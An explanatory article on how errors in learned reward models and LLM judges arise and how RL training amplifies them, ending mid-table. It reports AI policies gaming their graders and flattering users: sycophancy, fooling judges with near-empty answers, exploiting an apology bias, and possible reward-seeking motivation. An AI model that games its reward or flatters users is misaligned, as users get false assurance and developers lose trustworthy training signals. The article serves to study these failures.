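# How errors in learned reward models can gradually change what an AI system pursues

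## What is a reward model, and how could its errors change what an AI pursues?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that reads a request and a response and returns a number estimating how good the response is. AI developers use these scores to train another AI system, called the policy, which assigns a probability to each possible output. Training shifts those probabilities towards outputs with high scores. This is called reinforcement learning, or reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when the scores come from a model of human judgements.

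The reward model's score is an estimate, so it is sometimes wrong. A response's true reward is how good it is by the developers' intention, which nobody observes directly. Training instead raises the proxy reward, the number that the reward model returns. Suppose a user asks an assistant whether a business plan is sound, and the plan assumes sales will grow 20% a month for five years, which would multiply them more than 50,000 times. The plan is unsound, but if the reward model gives a little too much credit for agreeing with users, training will make "yes, this looks solid" more likely than it should be. The same pressure will act in every other conversation where the user has an opinion. The assistant may end up with only a habit of agreeing, or it may end up with a different aim from the one its developers had in mind.

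### Why developers learn the reward

Reinforcement learning repeats three steps. The policy produces an output in response to a prompt, a grader scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The grader can be a reward model or a fixed test. Group relative policy optimisation is a common current version in which the policy produces several answers to the same prompt, and an answer becomes more likely only if it scores above the group's average.

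For a board game, the grader can be a few lines of code, since the rules determine who won. Most of what people want from an assistant has no such rule. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. The reward would have to be calculated from the robot's sensor readings, and a simple formula would often reward behaviour that satisfies the formula but isn't what people wanted. People can recognise a well-scrambled egg, but having a person score every attempt would take far too long, because training requires hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Christiano and colleagues therefore fitted a model to a modest number of human judgements and used it to score the attempts. People then had to give feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. With 900 comparisons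 and less than an hour of training, a simulated robot learned to do backflips.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI brought the method to general-purpose language models by building InstructGPT from the earlier model GPT-3. Human raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion, and the training procedure became standard.

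### From comparisons to a score

Training a reward model starts with people, or now often other models, comparing outputs. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that qualities such as tone or politeness have no single correct response for a labeller to write, but choosing the better of two responses is often simple. Christiano and colleagues found that people were more consistent when comparing than when giving absolute scores. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers for GPT-3 to imitate, then ranked four to nine outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine outputs gives 36 pairwise comparisons.

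Next, the developers fit a reward model to the pairs. They usually start from a pretrained language model and replace its last layer with one that returns a single number, r. To connect that number with human choices they use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

If A and B have equal scores, the formula predicts that people will choose A 50% of the time. This rises to about 73% if A scores 1 point higher than B, 88% if the gap is 2 points, and 95% if it is 3. Chess ratings similarly use the difference between two players' ratings to predict how often one beats the other. Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. For each pair, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the human choice. The loss is 0.31 if the reward model scored the preferred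 answer 1 point higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scored that answer 1 point lower.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every answer's score would change no prediction. A reward model that scores every answer too high by the same amount therefore does no harm. Errors matter only when they change one answer's score relative to another's.

### Training against the score

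With the reward model in place, the developers train the policy to raise its score. Human labels are no longer needed at this stage: the InstructGPT team used 31,000 prompts without any, and the reward model graded whatever the policy wrote. The usual objective has two parts:

expected proxy reward − (1/b) × KL(policy ‖ reference policy)

KL divergence measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference policy, normally the model before reinforcement learning. It is the average, over outputs from the current policy, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each output has become. An answer that is now ten times as likely as it was under the reference policy contributes 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10, which lowers the reward by 2.3/b. Raising b, the optimisation pressure, weakens this penalty, so a policy that would have stayed close to the reference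 can change a lot for even a slight gain in score.

The penalty is needed because the reward model is imperfect. It was trained mostly on comparisons between outputs resembling the reference policy's, so its scores are less reliable for outputs that differ more from those. Liu and colleagues warn that a policy can drift from its starting point and exploit the reward model's weaknesses. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to limit overoptimisation, in which proxy reward keeps rising while true reward falls.

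Some developers now leave out the KL term. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) covers five training runs, none of which used one. Without this term, the objective no longer keeps the policy near its starting point, and how far the policy moves depends on factors such as the learning rate, the limits on each update and when the developers stop training.

### What supplies the reward in 2026

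Few developers now rely on a single reward model. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) explains that reward models fitted to preferences apply to almost any task but are hard to inspect, while automatic checks are reliable but need an outcome that a program can verify. Developers therefore match the grader to the task. According to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA's engineers ran the policy's answers to competitive-programming problems against tests and gave a reward of 1 for full credit and 0 for anything less. They used a language model to check answers in mathematics and science, and a generative reward model, which writes out its reasoning before it scores, for chat. The generative reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) assesses the strengths and weaknesses of two responses, gives each a helpfulness score and then ranks them.

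*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek dropped the older kind of reward model, which returns only a number, and had the policy itself judge responses to hard-to-verify tasks using rubrics. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds similar rubrics in the training of Kimi K2, GLM-5 and Qwen3, although the companies only partly document the practice.

A rubric is a list of criteria with weights. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual calculation, in which a model judge decides whether the response meets each criterion, and the reward is the sum of the weights of the criteria met, divided by the sum of all the positive weights. If the rubric for the business plan gives 5 points for spotting the impossible growth rate and 3 for an encouraging tone, an answer that only praises the plan scores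 3/8, or 0.375. If the judge wrongly marks the growth-rate criterion as met, the same answer scores 1. Such judges are therefore reward models too, and they make their own errors.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that judges using the rubric preferred the trained policy, while judges without it preferred the model from before training. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a more obvious failure in an Indian-language system, whose developers trained a judge of general helpfulness and optimised a policy against it. Where the task called for English, the share of outputs in the right script fell from 98.6% to 24.5%, and the policy often just copied the source text.

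Automatic tests have gaps as well. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on rule-based rewards alone, and the model mixed languages in its answers. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) reports that the company added later stages of fine-tuning and preference-based training to fix this in the model's successor.

Training against graders has grown greatly. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) reports that fine-tuning InstructGPT took less than 2% of the computing power used for pretraining. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) cites an estimate that post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, rose from 5% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined computing power in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026.

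### Noise and bias

A reward error is any difference between proxy reward and true reward on an output. Some reward errors begin as random noise, because labellers get tired, misread or click the wrong button. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. Suppose one answer's true reward is 1 higher than another's. Careful labellers would choose it 73% of the time, but random answers at that rate would lower the figure to 71%. A reward model trained on those choices without correcting for the random answers would shrink the difference to about 0.89, still ranking the better answer first. With enough comparisons, these mistakes largely cancel out. They never cancel completely, because the data are finite, and the remainder becomes small fixed errors on particular outputs in the finished reward model.

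Reward bias is a systematic error that favours some feature, such as length or agreement. If labellers compare two equally good answers, one flattering and one frank, and choose the flattering one 55% of the time, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the flattering answer a reward 0.2 higher. Ten thousand more comparisons from the same labellers would estimate that difference more precisely but not remove it. Because the favoured feature appears in answers to many kinds of prompts, the error repeatedly pushes the policy in the same direction.

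A grader's error rate therefore does not fully predict how much damage its errors do. Plesner and colleagues trained the same model on medical questions with different judges, then scored the results with stronger reference models. The model trained with GPT oss 20B as judge scored 0.37 and the one trained with Grok 4.20 scored 0.46, even though GPT oss 20B had agreed more closely with the reference models. This result fits the distinction between noise and bias, but the experiment did not establish whether bias caused the difference.

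After OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, in April 2025, the model showed a bias towards agreement and users complained of flattery. Lambert, in *Over Optimization*, cites a user who claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet and got the reply "That's incredibly powerful." In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news account of the episode, the update had introduced a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which weakened the influence of other reward models. A click of approval is evidence about an answer, but it is easier to get by agreeing with the user.

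### What can drift

Drift is a gradual change in a policy during training. The policy's behaviour, effective objective or motivation can change, and evidence of a change in one is weak evidence of a change in the others.

Behaviour is what the policy does. If the assistant endorsed 30% of flawed business plans early in training and endorses 45% now, its behaviour has drifted, which we can show just by counting endorsements.

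The effective objective is the reward function that best explains the policy's behaviour, whatever its developers intended. It can be inferred from the trade-offs the policy makes. An assistant that endorses a plan with a small flaw but objects to a ruinous one acts as though it were maximising accuracy plus a modest bonus for agreement. If it later endorses the ruinous plan too, the bonus has grown. Behaviour can also change while the effective objective stays the same. For example, an assistant will rightly agree more often if its users start bringing better plans. Christiano and colleagues found an odd effective objective when they trained an agent to play the video game Pong using a reward model fitted only to comparisons from the start of training. In some runs, the agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to very long rallies. The objective of not conceding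 points explains this behaviour much better than the objective of winning.

A system's motivation is whatever inside it guides its choices. The flattering verdict on the business plan could come from a habit, in which a user's stated opinion triggers agreeable phrases and nothing in the system represents a goal. It could come from something like a wish to please, in which the system aims at the user's approval and would try new means if the old ones failed. Or it could come from reward-seeking, in which the system acts on a belief about what earns reward from the grader. All three usually produce the same words, so to tell them apart, an observer has to find cases where they would produce different ones.

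| What guides the answer | The user will be pleased only by harsh criticism, but the system believes its grader favours praise | The user hopes for praise, but the system believes a strict fact-checker will grade the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Habit of agreeing | Praise | Praise |
| Wish to please the user | Criticism | Praise |
| Calculation about the grader | Praise | Criticism |

A real system may be a mixture of the rows. It could also have a more elaborate habit, such as switching to criticism whenever the prompt contains the word "harsh", which would look like a wish to please until someone phrased the request differently. A convincing test therefore needs many varied conflicts, and experiments are needed to determine whether current training produces anything beyond habits.

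The difference matters once the developers find the bias and correct the reward model. Further training would then tend to weaken a habit of agreeing, because agreement would no longer earn extra reward. A reward-seeking system would also stop flattering, probably sooner, but it would still seek reward, and the next error in the reward model would give it something new to pursue.

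## Where do reward models' errors come from?

Errors can enter a reward model at every stage of building it. Labellers may prefer the wrong answers or disagree about which are right, their comparisons may fit several scoring rules, and the pretrained model it is built from may already be biased towards some answers. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind fixes only some of these problems. Fixing the rest requires different labellers, different outputs to compare, or a different starting model.

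### Labellers' own leanings

A reward model reproduces whatever its labellers tend to favour. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers. They had GPT-4 describe how each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs, then estimated how each feature affected the choice. Agreement with the user was consistently among the strongest predictors, although truthfulness also helped. No feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

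Labellers may also choose an agreeable answer because they can't tell that it is wrong. Sharma and colleagues asked crowdworkers, who could not look anything up, to compare persuasive answers that endorsed a misconception with answers that corrected it and explained the mistake. The crowdworkers mostly chose the corrections, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. On the hardest ones, the reward model behind Claude 2 scored the persuasive error above the correction 45% of the time. This was a severe test because the researchers had picked each persuasive answer from 4,096 attempts.

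Users are often right, so agreeing with them is often appropriate. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore used a language model to assess whether each user's claim deserved agreement. The table shows how often labellers chose the more agreeable answer minus how often they chose the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

| Dataset and labellers | All comparisons | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
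|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF: crowdworkers imagining they were the user | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena: real users of a public website | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment: annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The crowdworkers favoured agreement much more when the user was right, while Chatbot Arena's voters favoured it most on moral claims that were wrong. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves a link between labeller bias and sycophancy in the trained policy, and conjectures that the bias is strongest when people label answers to their own prompts. The results on moral claims fit that conjecture, but the overall results do not, because HH-RLHF has the larger gap.

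Answers that rightly agree with the user can still mislead a reward model. If most users in the data are right, the better answer will usually agree with them, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that the reward model may learn to reward agreement in general. Collecting more votes from the same people would not fix this. Using different labellers or instructions might, as the small gap in Community Alignment suggests, although that dataset also contains different prompts and answers.

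### Disagreement among labellers

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that every answer has one true reward and that labellers who choose differently do so by chance, but often they want different things. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2024) examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of answers. In 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other, labellers favoured opposite answers and at least one of them felt strongly. In samples of these cases from the two datasets, answer length played a part in 38% and 44% of the disagreements, and factual or other errors in only 14% and 24%. For example, one user had asked whether gold or silver makes a better necklace for a gift, and labellers split between a 356-word answer and a 53-word one.

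A reward model's scores may barely reflect disagreement between labellers. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on combined helpfulness ratings on a five-point scale. On average, it scored the two answers being compared 1.57 points apart when labellers agreed, and 1.34 points apart when they strongly favoured opposite answers.

The common practice of combining labels by majority vote makes this worse. Suppose 60% of people prefer short answers for some kind of question. Fitting a reward model to their individual votes would give short answers a reward advantage of 0.41. But if developers ask five people about each pair and keep only the majority's choice, short answers will win 68% of the time, and their advantage will rise to 0.77. Either way, training pushes the policy towards short answers for everyone, including the 40% who prefer long ones.

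People also give different answers when asked to make the same comparison again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that ten participants who repeated 75 comparisons after three days chose the same answer 68% of the time. That is the rate expected if people pick their usual favourite 80% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Collecting more comparisons averages out this inconsistency but does not remove real differences in taste between people.

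Those differences are easy to miss in summary figures. In *Whose Gold?* (2026), crowdworkers and experts disagreed substantially about individual pairs of answers, yet their choices ranked six AI models in the same order. A reward model has to score individual answers, and the disagreement remains at that level.

### Several reward functions can fit the same comparisons

The reward can remain uncertain even when labellers are perfectly consistent. Liu and colleagues show this for a reward that is a weighted sum of features. Each comparison depends only on the difference between two answers' scores, so it provides information about a feature's weight only if the two answers differ in that feature. If every answer in the data is polite, a reward model can't learn from the comparisons how much to penalize rudeness.

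Features that always differ together cause a similar problem. Suppose that in every labelled pair one answer is both more accurate and longer, by one unit each, and that labellers choose it 88% of the time. The two weights must then add up to 2, but the data do not determine how to divide them:

| Weight on accuracy | Weight on length | Predicted wins for the long, accurate answer over a short, inaccurate one | Predicted wins for a short, accurate answer over a long, inaccurate one |
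|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 88% | 88% |
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 50% |
| 0 | 2 | 88% | 12% |

All three reward functions fit the labelled pairs equally well, and a million more pairs of the same kind would not distinguish them. Pairs comparing a short, accurate answer with a long, inaccurate one would distinguish them quickly. Real features are rarely perfectly correlated, so ordinary data also help, but slowly. If accuracy and length had a correlation of 0.95 across pairs, estimating their separate weights would take about ten times as many comparisons as if they were uncorrelated.

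*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) notes that, for this reason, reward models trained on the same data can behave very differently on unfamiliar inputs. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested three reward models that share a training pipeline but start from different pretrained models. They chose questions that each reward model got right, then added a user's suggestion of a wrong answer. The three reward models switched to the wrong answer 24%, 31% and 43% of the time. The one that switched most often was also by far the smallest, so size may explain part of the difference.

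### Features that accompany quality

Length is hard to separate from quality because a thorough answer usually takes more words than a careless one. Singhal and colleagues found in 2023 that reward models often score long answers highly whether or not they are helpful. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) covers similar biases towards features such as bold text, exclamation marks, the number of paragraphs and words repeated from the question.

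Fein and colleagues used school mathematics problems to separate the effect of length from that of correctness. For each problem they generated a wrong answer, a correct answer of about the same length, and a padded version of the correct answer. The padded answers averaged 477 words and the unpadded correct ones 171. A reward model with no length bias would prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether or not it was padded. An older reward model built on DeBERTa, a small language model, did no better than chance when the correct answer was unpadded, but usually chose the correct answer when it was padded. Several newer reward models had the opposite bias and were more likely to choose the wrong answer when the correct one was padded. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and apparently overcorrected.

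A confident tone has a similar effect. Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of some answers. All five reward models they tested preferred an unhedged wrong answer to a hedged wrong one, and hedging the correct answer lowered their accuracy by an average of 22.6%. Training a policy on such scores would reward it for sounding certain about the business plan even when certainty isn't warranted.

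*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy persistently exploited this, collecting inflated rewards until training collapsed. Such an accidental association could easily arise from sensible labels. When an assistant can't do what a user asks, the better of two responses may well be the one that apologises. Adding more examples like that would strengthen the association, while adding examples in which the response with a needless apology was judged worse would weaken it.

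### Leanings inherited from the pretrained model

The pretrained language model inside a reward model already makes some answers more probable than others. Fitting the reward model to preference data changes these tendencies only as far as the data require. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, gave reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had them score every token (a word or piece of a word) in their vocabularies as an answer. A reward model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love". One built on Meta's Llama gave them to variations of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

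Among ten leading reward models, those built on Llama gave higher ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", while those built on Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "friends". Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the probabilities that the pretrained models gave to these words before any preference training.

They then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. On a set of 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed for about the first third of training, then stopped closing. In other runs, roughly 100,000 comparisons largely removed it, but reward models built on Qwen still differed from both of the others after that many. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons, perhaps because their training method was designed to preserve the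 original models' ability to generate text. More data therefore reduces inherited leanings, but no fixed amount guarantees their removal. These tests used one-word answers, so they do not measure how much the leanings affect the score of a full-length response.

### Outputs that the training data did not cover

A reward model's training data can cover only a tiny share of possible outputs. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible 100-token answers. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) explains that the labelled outputs usually come from an early policy, so the reward model must increasingly extrapolate as training changes the policy. For example, if the early assistant never supported a business plan with invented market statistics, labellers would have had no chance to mark such an answer down, and the reward model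 might score the statistics as useful detail.

Huang and colleagues derive an upper limit on a fixed reward model's average error. One part of this limit grows in proportion to the distance between the policy's current outputs and its original ones. The limit therefore allows a larger error as that distance grows, but does not prove that the error will increase.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives an example from best-of-N sampling, in which a reward model picks the highest-scoring of N answers. One long response to a math question set out its reasoning step by step but reached the wrong answer and did not follow the required format. The reward model still scored it at the 99.8th percentile of all the responses. A separate detector flagged the response as unlike the training data, probably because of its format.

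Collecting more comparisons between the early policy's outputs would do little to reduce such errors. Labeling the newer outputs would help, at least until the policy changed again.

### Errors of model judges

When a language model replaces human labellers or scores outputs directly, it brings its own biases. Pan and colleagues list self-preference, where a model favours its own outputs, and position bias, where the order of the answers affects the verdict. Reward models fitted to preference data can also be sensitive to a particular model's style. Fein and colleagues measured how typical each response was of each of ten language models' writing and correlated this with the response's reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but every reward model had correlations of between 0.2 and 0.4, positive or negative, with some individual models' styles. These correlations could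 partly reflect quality, if some of the ten models write better answers than others.

The instructions given to a judge can also introduce bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked for values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that might lead a judge to reward agreement. They then trained a small Llama model with rubrics that either emphasised or suppressed each value. After 1,000 steps, the models trained with emphasis agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often. The experiment shows that a well-meant rubric can encourage sycophancy, but not how often this happens, because the researchers searched for values likely to cause trouble and randomly chosen values had effects in both directions.

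Good instructions don't guarantee good labels either. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), Gemma chose between responses guided by the constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. A reward model fitted to Gemma's choices still gave sycophancy a positive weight.

Some LLM judges accept answers with no content. Zhao, Liu and colleagues discovered this when a training run collapsed (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025). The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, had a correct reference answer for each question and only had to decide whether the policy's response matched it. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, often just "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step", and the judge kept accepting them.

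The researchers then gave a range of judges ten empty responses, including a blank space and a single colon. On questions from many subjects, Llama 3 70B accepted them 66% of the time on average, Qwen2.5-72B 51% and GPT-4o 10%. OpenAI's o1 and Claude 4 accepted less than 1%. The much smaller Qwen2.5-7B accepted only 9%, so larger judges are not necessarily safer. Asking the judge to reason before its verdict or taking the majority of several verdicts did not reliably help.

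Targeted data worked much better. Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 opening sentences from model-written solutions, all labelled as invalid answers, to 160,000 existing training examples. Judges trained on the combined set accepted almost none of the ten empty responses, even though the researchers had kept those exact phrases out of the added examples.

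## Why does training enlarge a small bias in the reward?

If a reward model scores agreeable answers slightly too high, the trained policy can become much too agreeable. Training multiplies the odds of higher-scoring answers, and the multiplier grows exponentially with optimisation pressure. An error's effect also depends on what the policy already tends to do, and some errors are harmless or even helpful.

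### How scores become probabilities

For any one prompt, a single policy maximises the usual objective of expected proxy reward minus (1/b) × KL divergence from the starting policy:

new probability of an output = old probability × exp(b × reward) / Z

Z is the average of exp(b × reward) over the starting policy's outputs, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check that no policy does better, solve this formula for the reward and substitute the result into the objective. For any policy π, the objective then equals

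(1/b) × log Z − (1/b) × KL(π ‖ reweighted policy)

The first term is the same for every π. KL divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise, so the reweighted policy is the best one.

Suppose 10% of an assistant's answers to a flawed business plan endorse it, and the reward model gives those answers 0.5 more than all the others, which score equally. Training to the optimum multiplies the odds of an endorsement by exp(0.5 × b):

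| Optimisation pressure b | Odds multiplied by | Share of answers endorsing the plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 1 | 10% |
| 1 | 1.6 | 15% |
| 2 | 2.7 | 23% |
| 4 | 7.4 | 45% |
| 8 | 54.6 | 86% |

The share depends on b and the reward gap only through their product. If labellers choose flattery 55% of the time, the gap is 0.2, and the share would also reach 86% at b = 20.

In practice, b can be even higher. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained language models with a KL weight of 0.01, so b was 100. At that value, a gap of 0.5 would multiply the odds by more than 10^21. No real run gets near that optimum, and theirs made only two passes over about 10,000 prompts. When the penalty is this weak, the formula shows the direction in which training pushes the policy, but how far the policy moves depends largely on the learning rate and the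 length of the run.

### The covariance rule

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the reweighting formula to calculate how much any behaviour will change:

change in behaviour = Cov(behaviour, exp(b × reward)) / Z

The covariance, taken over the starting policy's outputs, is positive if outputs that show the behaviour tend to get larger weights. When b is small, exp(b × reward) is close to 1 + b × reward, so the change is approximately b × Cov(behaviour, reward).

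For a behaviour that an output either shows or doesn't, this covariance equals p(1 − p) times the reward gap, where p is the behaviour's starting share. In the business-plan example it is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.045. The approximation therefore predicts a rise of 4.5 percentage points at b = 1, and the true rise is 5.5. At b = 8 it predicts a share of 46% instead of the true 86%, because it keeps using the starting share. The true growth rate is p(1 − p) times the gap with p as the current share, so growth speeds up until the share reaches 50% and then slows down.

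A policy that almost never shows a behaviour therefore changes little at first. If only 0.1% of answers endorsed the plan, the same bias would raise the share to 0.16% at b = 1, 5% at b = 8 and 75% at b = 16, so a developer who checked early would see almost no change. A policy that nearly always shows the behaviour also changes little, from 99% to 99.4% at b = 1. Shapira and colleagues point out that a model that is confident of the facts whatever the user believes has little sycophancy for training to amplify.

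Under the covariance rule, training can increase a behaviour that the reward model doesn't directly reward. If accurate answers happen to be longer, training with a reward model that scores only accuracy will still make answers longer. A change in behaviour therefore doesn't prove that there is an error in the reward.

### Selecting the best of N answers

Best-of-N sampling can also amplify a bias, without any training. Shapira and colleagues show that the change in a behaviour is then

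N × Cov(behaviour, U^(N−1))

where U is the share of the starting policy's answers that score no higher than the given one. Suppose again that 10% of answers endorse the plan. If they are also the top-scoring 10%, the selected answer will endorse it 19% of the time with N = 2, 34% with N = 4 and 81% with N = 16. If endorsements are spread evenly through the ranking, the share stays at 10% for every N.

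Best-of-N selection uses only the order of the scores, so a bias of 0.01 that always puts endorsements on top does as much damage as a bias of 10. Under the KL penalty, the size of the gap between scores matters too. The two methods can still give similar results overall. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) applied both to reward models trained on varying numbers of comparisons. The score from a gold reward model, which stands in for the true reward, improved with more comparisons in the same way for both methods.

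### From labellers' choices to a reward gap

Shapira and colleagues prove that the gap in mean reward between agreeing and correcting answers equals the average log-odds that labellers choose the agreeing answer, taken over pairs of such answers drawn from the starting policy. The proof assumes that the reward model learns from unlimited comparisons and that people's choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula.

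Agreeing answers can win most comparisons against corrections and still have a lower mean reward, because the mean reward depends on average log-odds rather than the number of wins. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers are mild and beat a correction 60% of the time, while the other 10% endorse something dangerous and win only 1% of the time. Labellers then choose agreement in 54% of comparisons, but the average log-odds is −0.09.

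Training on that reward would make the policy agree less under very weak pressure, but more under stronger pressure. If 10% of answers agreed at the start and all corrections scored the same, about 13% would agree at b = 1, because training would nearly eliminate the dangerous endorsements while making the mild ones more common. The gap in mean reward is therefore a reliable guide only when b is small. As b rises, the highest-scoring outputs have more influence, especially if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, so that a few outputs get extreme scores.

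The link between bias and gap also weakens when people's choices don't fit the Bradley-Terry formula. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers in which the average log-odds is +0.32 but the fitted reward gap is −0.07. They prove that the gap can fall short of the average log-odds by at most e/(d(1 − d)). Here e is the formula's average error in predicting choices, and every choice probability lies between d and 1 − d. If d is 10% and the average error is 2 percentage points, this bound is 0.22, large enough to cancel the 0.2 gap in the flattery example.

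### Does the reward gap predict sycophancy?

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the assistant with "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers when instructed to support the user and 64 when instructed to be accurate. They scored all the answers with three public reward models of about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The larger reward models did no better than the smallest.

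They next split the prompts by the sign of this gap and ran best-of-N selection on answers from a different language model. As N increased, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward model favoured agreement and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. The same language model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before, though this is only one trained model.

The reward models favoured correction on most prompts, so optimising against them could reduce sycophancy overall while increasing it on a large minority of questions. The size of that minority is uncertain because the two instructions may have produced answers that differed in tone or length as well as agreement, and the researchers did not control for this.

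They also derive a correction. Among all policies that agree with false beliefs no more often than the starting policy does, one is closest in KL divergence to the ordinary optimum. Developers can reach it by subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false belief:

penalty = (1/b) × log(average weight of agreeing answers / average weight of correcting answers)

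The weight is exp(b × reward), and the penalty is zero if the formula gives a negative number. In the business-plan example, the penalty is 0.5 at every b, which exactly cancels the bias and keeps endorsements at 10%, their rate before training. In the example with mild and dangerous endorsements, the penalty at b = 1 is 0.30, even though agreeing answers have the lower mean reward.

The penalty requires a detector for agreement with false beliefs, and training can exploit that detector's errors too. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty, though they cite earlier work in which subtracting an agreement signal reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection. Their theory also assumes that training reaches the exact optimum, which real runs only approximate.

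### Predicting drift before training

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu et al., 2026) tested the reweighting formula against full reinforcement learning, using simulated robots. In one task, the robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, and a reward model called Robometer scored its attempts from camera images. Before training, the robot succeeded in 17% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14%. Training on Robometer's scores raised success by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer openings by 10.9. Training on the simulator's record of task completion raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer openings by only 1.6, a change within the margin of error.

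A reward model can rank good outcomes above bad ones and still make a bad outcome more common. Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer openings and 0.32 for all attempts together. Under weak pressure, an outcome becomes more common if its mean reward is above the average of everything it can replace. Most attempts were failures that achieved little and scored low, so both kinds of drawer opening became more common as those failures became rarer.

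The formula needs only attempts from the untrained policy, so Luo and colleagues could predict results before training. In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube and ignore a decoy. The untrained robot chose a cube by its position, so when it stacked the decoy, it usually did so instead of stacking the target. The prediction therefore depended on which of the two scored higher. The researchers predicted that decoy stacking would increase in one of three arrangements. It rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and fell to zero in the other two.

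In nine such studies, the researchers correctly predicted every time whether the reward model would increase wrong-object actions. They made the predictions before training in seven of the studies. In one study, they changed the reward instead of the task by putting the other drawers back in their original positions before rendering the images for Robometer. This lowered the average score of wrong-drawer openings to 0.19, below the overall average of 0.27. Training with this reward then produced no more wrong-drawer openings than training on task completion did.

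These are good results for a simple formula, but they cover only two tasks, and using the formula requires someone to judge correctly which outcomes can replace which. Full training also creates behaviour that the starting policy never showed, and reweighting that policy's attempts can't predict this new behaviour.

### Which errors matter?

The reweighting formula describes where training would end up, but not how it gets there. In practice, developers use policy gradient methods, which repeatedly adjust the policy towards outputs that score above its current average. Shang and colleagues analysed this process for a simple policy that gives each output a number, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. If the outputs have no features in common, each logit changes at this rate:

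rate of change = output's probability × (output's reward − policy's average reward)

An output's influence on training therefore depends on how likely it already is. Shang and colleagues use this to sort reward errors by their effect on true reward:

| Reward error | Effect |
|---|---|
| A bad output scores higher than the best output | Harmful: the policy can settle on the bad output |
| A bad output scores above the policy's average but below the best output, and starts out more likely than the best output | Harmful: the policy can stall on the bad output |
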